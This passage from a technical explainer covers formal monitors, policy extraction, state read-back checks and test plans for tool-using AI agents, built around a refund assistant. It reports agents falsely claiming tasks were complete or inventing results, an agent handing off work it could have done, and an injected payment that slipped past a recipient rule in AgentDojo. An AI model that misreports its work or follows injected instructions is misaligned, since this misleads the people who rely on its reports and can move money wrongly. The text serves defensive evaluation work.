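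Agent-C's regeneration differs from blocking mainly with open-weight models, where it can keep the valid part of a call. With a commercial model, it discards the whole call, tries again and eventually supplies an error message, which is close to blocking with an explanation.

Planning had the largest effect, though on the shop tasks most of that effect had little to do with safety. Without a guardrail, Opus 4.6 completed only 53.5 per cent of these tasks, even counting runs with violations. It often looked up everything it needed and then handed the customer to an employee instead of making the change. The plan specified which change to make and when. On Toolathlon, Opus did worse with Soteria. It completed 18.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 30.2 per cent without a guardrail when runs with violations are counted. Planning seems to suit work that follows standard procedures. It can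 be expensive, because Soteria writes a new plan at every turn of a conversation. With Opus, an airline task cost 80 cents instead of 32.

If the refund assistant uses the combined `refund_order` tool, a monitor that returns a reason with each denial should be enough. Planning would be worthwhile if customers could combine refunds, exchanges and changes of address in one request.

### When the formula and the written policy disagree

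The 100 per cent figures all measure conformance to a formal policy. If the formula is wrong, the monitor will enforce the wrong rule every time. For example, the airline cancellation rule printed by He and colleagues treats a ticket as business class if an earlier lookup showed that it was, so it doesn't exclude the workaround of upgrading the ticket and looking it up again. Kamath and colleagues' refund rule has a similar gap for gift cards.

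Sankar and colleagues had a language model judge the τ²-bench runs against the written policy. It flagged 9.7 per cent of runs without LeanGuard and 6.5 per cent of runs with LeanGuard and explanations, although none of the runs in the second group broke the formal policy. An audit found that some of these flags were the judge's errors, while others concerned faulty records of consent or requirements that the formal policy left out. The 6.5 per cent therefore reflects more than the differences between the written and formal policies.

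Mistakes are common when a language model writes the formulas. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model extract rules from the airline and shop policies of τ²-bench. Defects would have kept 36.7 per cent of the candidate rules for the airline and 13.2 per cent of those for the shop from working. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action, and the model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until then, including the two tools that perform the authentication. Another rule would have required the customer's confirmation just to check a flight's status. Others referred to arguments that their tools don't have.

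NOMOS finds such defects by comparing each rule with the tools' definitions, which requires neither a solver nor a proof. It then repairs or rejects the defective rules. This step is still needed with a stronger model, since 6 of 91 candidate rules from a frontier model also used arguments that didn't exist.

These checks can't detect a rule that works but has the wrong meaning. Yu and colleagues therefore also replay runs recorded without a monitor against the finished rules. During development, one rule would have refused 95.9 per cent of a tool's calls in runs that had completed their task, a clear sign that it was too strict. Replaying successful runs is less useful for finding rules that are too loose.

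With the finished rules in place, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the shop. Yu and colleagues measured this against a separate formal version of the policy, so the remaining violations indicate what the extracted rules missed. The airline's starting figure depends on how one reads the written policy. It is 36.8 per cent if one confirmation may cover a batch of changes.

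A single rule can be both too loose and too strict. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, NOMOS allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who appeared in the account's history. The rule stopped every payment to the attacker's account in 288 attacked runs. But in eight of those runs, the agent sent the injected payment to a known recipient, which the rule allowed. The rule also refused a legitimate bill payment because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill.

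The shop should therefore check the written policy and the formulas against each other. Someone can go through the written policy clause by clause and look for the formula that covers each one. He and colleagues did this, and formalising each benchmark's policy took them a few hours. They still had to correct some formulas and add missing ones while auditing their results, so their final policies may fit the test tasks better than they would fit new ones. The shop could also have a solver produce short runs that the formulas allow or forbid, and ask an employee who knows only the written policy whether each run should be allowed.

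An agent performing equally well under two versions of a policy doesn't show that the versions are equivalent. Kamath and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop policy into Agent-C's language, and Qwen3-8B got the same scores with the translation as with the handwritten version. But the two versions weren't identical, and the ordinary shop tasks may not have covered the cases where they differ.

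The comparison can also reveal mistakes in the written policy. Li and colleagues found that a skill from the internet company Cloudflare contained an example that broke the skill's rule about secrets. NVIDIA's instructions for submitting computing jobs did not limit retries, so an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs that occupied expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem after Li and colleagues reported it.

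The refund rule has a gap of this sort. Suppose a customer paid for the lamp with 15 euros from a gift card and 25 euros from a credit card. The formula assumes every order has a single payment method, and the written rule doesn't specify how to split the 40-euro refund between them.

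## Verifying what the tools did and how far a guarantee reaches

Even a complete refund policy covers only the tool calls. Once the monitor allows a call to issue_refund for 40 euros on order 4417, the effect depends on the tool's code. A tool can do more than its description states, such as sending the customer's name to an analytics company. It can also return "paid" without paying, or return an error after paying.

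Models often miss such problems. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) made tools misbehave in 24 multi-step tasks with six models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in 58.8 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 per cent of trials in which nothing was wrong. Telling the agent in the prompt to check each result made no measurable difference.

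The agent's final report is no better as evidence. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on simulated services that sometimes failed. Agents reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6 to 26 per cent of runs with tool faults ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained.

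### Reading the state back

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, distinguish the response channel, which carries the tool's answer, from the effect channel, through which the tool changes the world. The scaffold has to check the effect without relying on the answer:

1. Before the call, it saves the values that the tool's contract mentions.
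2. After the call, it reads them again by a route that doesn't go through the tool.
3. It tests the whole postcondition. Checking only that a record exists isn't enough, because the record may lack its amount.
4. It tests the frame condition by looking for changes outside the permitted set.
5. It compares the shop's data with the outside service's own record.

Each check returns true, false or unknown. "Unknown" is needed because some services take a while to show recent changes. The checks only read data, so the scaffold can safely repeat them.

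Suppose issue_refund writes the refund to the shop's database but, because of a bug, never sends it to the payment service, and the tool still returns "paid".

| Where the scaffold looks | Before | After | Required by the contract | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop database, refunds on 4417 | 0 | 40 | 40 | True |
| Shop database, everything else the tool can write | Saved copy | Same | No change | True |
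| Payment service, refunds with identifier $k$ | None | None | One, for 40 euros, to the original card | False or unknown |

A scaffold that checked only the shop's database would accept this refund, because the faulty tool wrote the number stored there. The payment service's record is independent of the tool, as long as the scaffold reads it directly with its own read-only credential.

The scaffold now waits for the maximum delay given in the service's documentation and reads again. If the refund is still missing, it repeats the call with the same $k$. Here that doesn't help, because the tool finds $k$ in the shop's database and returns "paid" again. The scaffold should then stop and pass the case to an employee, without recording the refund in the ledger or emailing the customer. The employee has to reset the total in the shop's database before getting the refund paid, or the limit on refunds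 will block the real payment.

Every night, the shop should also compare its own list of the day's refunds with the payment service's list. A refund that only the shop lists is a missing payment, while one that only the service lists may be a duplicate or a payment made by another route.

The algorithm that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues propose would miss the faulty refund, because it accepts "success" without checking and reads the state only after an ambiguous answer. Checking after a "success" as well would take an extra read per refund, which seems worthwhile for payments. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) gives some evidence for such checks from computer-aided design. Agents wrongly claimed to be done in 22 of 156 cases when they answered in a single attempt, and in 5 of 156 when they had to measure the result before claiming success.

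### When reading back isn't enough

After a timeout, the first request may still be on its way. Li proves that no amount of checking solves this by itself. The request may be lost, or it may go through in an hour, and until then every read gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that completes the task when the request is lost has to send it again, so it also resends when the request is only delayed, causing a duplicate.

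In Li's tests, the six strongest models read the state back when the reply alone was lost, and they duplicated the action in only 0.5 per cent of runs. The duplication rate was 56 per cent when the request was still on its way. It was 74 per cent when the network delivered a request twice, in which case the agent received no error that could have prompted a check.

Being able to read the state back sometimes raised the rate of duplicate actions. When agents could not check an action, they mostly asked a human operator, and the duplicate rate was 13 per cent. The rate was 28 to 31 per cent for actions that they could check but that accepted no idempotency key, because agents trusted a read that came too early.

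Waiting before checking works if the service guarantees a short maximum delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes avoided duplicates in 99 per cent of runs. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour avoided them in only 84 per cent. Idempotency keys on every action cut the overall duplicate rate from 28 to 4 per cent without any waiting. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. The scaffold should therefore create the key, as in the contract for issue_refund.

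### Haven

Reading the state back reveals only effects in the places the scaffold checks. It wouldn't reveal that a tool had sent a customer's name to an analytics company. The tool's MCP annotations wouldn't reliably reveal this either, because its developer can set them wrongly.

Haven finds such effects in the tool's code. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the approach in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*. Their main example is `write_file`, a tool that saves text to a file. They added code that also sends the length of the text to an outside server, which the description doesn't mention. The protection has four parts:

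1. Static analysis examines the code without running it and considers every path the program could take. It looks for functions that write files or use the network, including those the tool calls indirectly.
2. The analysis produces a synopsis, which is a short list of possible effects. For `write_file`, the synopsis states that the path and the text can influence a file write, and that the text can influence a network write.
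3. The tool's developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox that checks the actual file path or web address at run time. The analysis confirms that the wrappers are in place and that the tool can't alter their settings.
4. Before each call, a policy engine on the user's side compares the synopsis with the policy for that call. If it allows the call, it also sends the settings for the sandboxes.

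The analysis alone would be too strict. It can't determine which path the model will supply, so it would have to reject any tool that might write outside the project folder. The sandbox has the path and can permit the harmless writes. The synopsis is enough to handle the hidden network message, because the engine uses it to reject the call if the text is confidential.

Adam and colleagues tested the prototype in three scenarios, each with an intended version and a harmful one. In one, an agent publishes a project on GitHub, and in the harmful version the project contains a secret key. They recorded sessions with two Claude Haiku models and replayed them under four kinds of protection.

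| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis only | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

This shows that the combination can work, but not how often it would work. Adam and colleagues call the results preliminary. They chose the scenarios and assumed that a correct policy was available for every call. A replayed session also can't show what an agent would try after a call was blocked.

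The prototype analyses tools written in Rust, and Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms with Python and JavaScript. If the tool runs on someone else's server, a full system also needs remote attestation, a hardware-backed check that the running program is the one that was analysed.

For the refund assistant, Haven could block a payment tool that contacts an analytics company. But the prototype filters network traffic by domain, so it can't distinguish a refund of 40 euros from one of 400 at the same payment service. Haven also limits what a tool may do but doesn't confirm what the tool did, so the shop would still need to check the payment record.

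### Where errors enter long runs

A tool may also do exactly what the call requested even though the agent went wrong much earlier. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that restoring the agent's earlier state would often not have helped. They also traced where each failure began.

The runs came from two public collections in which teams of agents answered questions or wrote programs. Claude read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields. It looked for the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, any evidence against the error, and the controls that could have caught it. People had already marked a decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. The fault Claude identified was within one step of that mistake in 52 of these runs and came before it in 37, often because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that a later step acted on.

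Errors entered early, with the median fault coming 18 per cent of the way through a run. The fault was a wrong decision despite adequate information in 42 per cent of runs, and something an agent had made up in 26 per cent. In 68 runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. An agent or tool detected a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false assumption behind it.

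The table shows the controls that would have reached the most runs. A run can count towards several controls, but it has only one most direct control.

| Control | Could have caught the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Task contract fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
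| Recording the source of every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Runtime policy on actions | 30 | 3 |

These figures come from a model's judgments about traces. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the agents with the controls, and they had no second human reading of the records to measure agreement. They included only failed runs, so the study can't show how often a control would disrupt a run that was going well. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the figures may not apply to payments.

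Still, the finding about unused evidence suggests a simple improvement. If the model confuses order 4417 with 4471, get_order returns another customer's name, and the model may ignore it. Ordinary code can compare that name with the logged-in customer's name every time.

### Judging a claimed guarantee

Developers of agent systems often claim to prevent some kind of failure completely. These questions help in judging such claims:

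- Does the claim concern calls, effects or finished tasks?
- Which components belong to the trusted base?
- Who wrote the policy and the tools' contracts, and who checked them?
- Did the developers prove the claim or only observe it in tests?
- If they observed it, how many independent cases did they try, and who chose them?
- What happens when an assumption fails?

Here are the answers for some of the systems above, in brief.

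| System | Claim | Basis | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | The monitor applies its policy exactly | Proof | The policy is right and the facts supplied are true |
| Soteria | A verified plan obeys the policy | Proof | The tools' contracts are accurate |
| TACIT | Code can't leak wrapped secrets | Proof of the core, plus tests | The compiler, library and runtime work correctly |
| Cordon | It stopped 45 of 45 harmful workflows | Tests | New dangers resemble the ones its developers built |

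The shop has its own rule that refunds never exceed the price. The proof of that rule assumes, among other things, that issue_refund pays exactly the amount in its argument. Reading back the payment record tests this assumption on every refund, but only after the money has moved. This check also adds the payment service's record to the trusted base.

The trusted base also includes the scaffold, which can fail. In one of the collections that Wang and colleagues used, a content filter crashed 26 of 58 runs. In 25 of these, the scaffold then output a final answer that no agent had produced.

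### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the probability of no failures at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit on $p$ is the value for which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it is good when $n$ is above about 30. With 45 clean trials, it gives a limit of 6.7 per cent (the exact value is 6.4). A shop with 10,000 refunds a year could still have several hundred failures. To support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000, the shop would need about 3,000 clean trials. For Haven's three blocked cases, the exact formula gives a limit of 63 per cent.

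The trials also have to be independent. Cordon's 45 workflows combine nine kinds of defence with five kinds of risk. If all nine workflows with the same risk always had the same outcome, there would effectively be only five trials, and the limit would be 45 per cent. The effective number of trials is probably between five and 45. Li adjusts for this dependence because many of his test runs share a template. Several models had no duplicates in one group of tests, but the adjusted intervals still reach up to 9 per cent.

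Even a correct limit applies only to cases like the ones tested. The rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the system will face. Cases chosen by its developers are not a random sample, and an attacker will search for the ones they didn't think of. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) reports a silent-failure rate of 0.0 per cent with its verifier, compared with 13.2 to 17.6 per cent for methods without one. It rightly warns that this result, which comes from its own test templates, is not a universal guarantee.

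### Conformance and task success

A refund assistant that refuses every request has 100 per cent conformance to the refund policy, but it is useless. Dantas and colleagues recommend measuring the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking the policy.

Separate figures for conformance and success don't determine the safe success rate. Suppose 95 of 100 runs comply with the policy and 80 complete the task. The safe success rate is 75 per cent if all five violations happened in runs that completed the task, but 80 per cent if they all happened in runs that failed.

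The difference can be much larger. Dantas and colleagues cite a study on τ-bench in which a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. They call this the verifier tax. The evidence for it comes from a single study, and the results with Agent-C and Soteria show that enforcement can also raise the safe success rate.

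*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple read-only checks before each tool call raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Many failures on these tasks were wrong final states that produced no error message.

### A test plan for the refund assistant

The shop can test its assistant against a simulated payment service that records every payment and produces faults on purpose.

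| Fault | How the test produces it | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout before payment | The service drops the request | One payment, after a retry with the same $k$ |
| Timeout after payment | The service pays but drops the reply | One payment |
| Late payment | The service reports a timeout and pays 90 seconds later | One payment |
| Duplicate delivery | The network delivers the same request twice | One payment |
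| Concurrent edit | A script changes the ledger row between the assistant's read and write | The total includes both changes |
| False price | get_order returns 56 euros for a lamp that cost 40 | No refund above 40 euros |
| False success | issue_refund returns "paid" without paying | The read-back finds the gap, and no email goes out |
| Crash between commit and logging | The test stops the scaffold after the payment but before it logs the result | After the restart, one payment and one ledger entry |

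The three timeouts must look identical to the assistant, as they do in Li's tests, or it could tell from the error message which one occurred. The shop should grade each run by the simulated service's record, because the final balance alone would not show that the assistant had paid a customer twice and then charged them again.

The shop also needs to check that its test software produced each intended fault. Two of Kraishan's faults occurred in only 71 and 74 per cent of the trials meant to contain them, because the agent never called the affected tool in the others. Counting those other trials as passes would make the assistant look better than it is. The shop needs runs without faults for comparison, too. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time, so a different final state in a run with a fault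 doesn't prove that the fault caused the difference.

The tests should use the same prompt and software libraries as the live system. When Li removed the prompt's instruction to do everything exactly once, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 per cent for faults that a read-back could resolve. With automatic retries, which many client libraries perform without informing the model, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 per cent.

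With 300 clean runs for each of the eight faults, the rule of three gives a limit of 1 per cent per fault. The eight faults together take 2,400 runs, or about 37 million tokens at the average length of Li's runs. The complaints, amounts and timing must vary between runs, since repeating one case 300 times mostly tests that case. The shop should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt or a tool.
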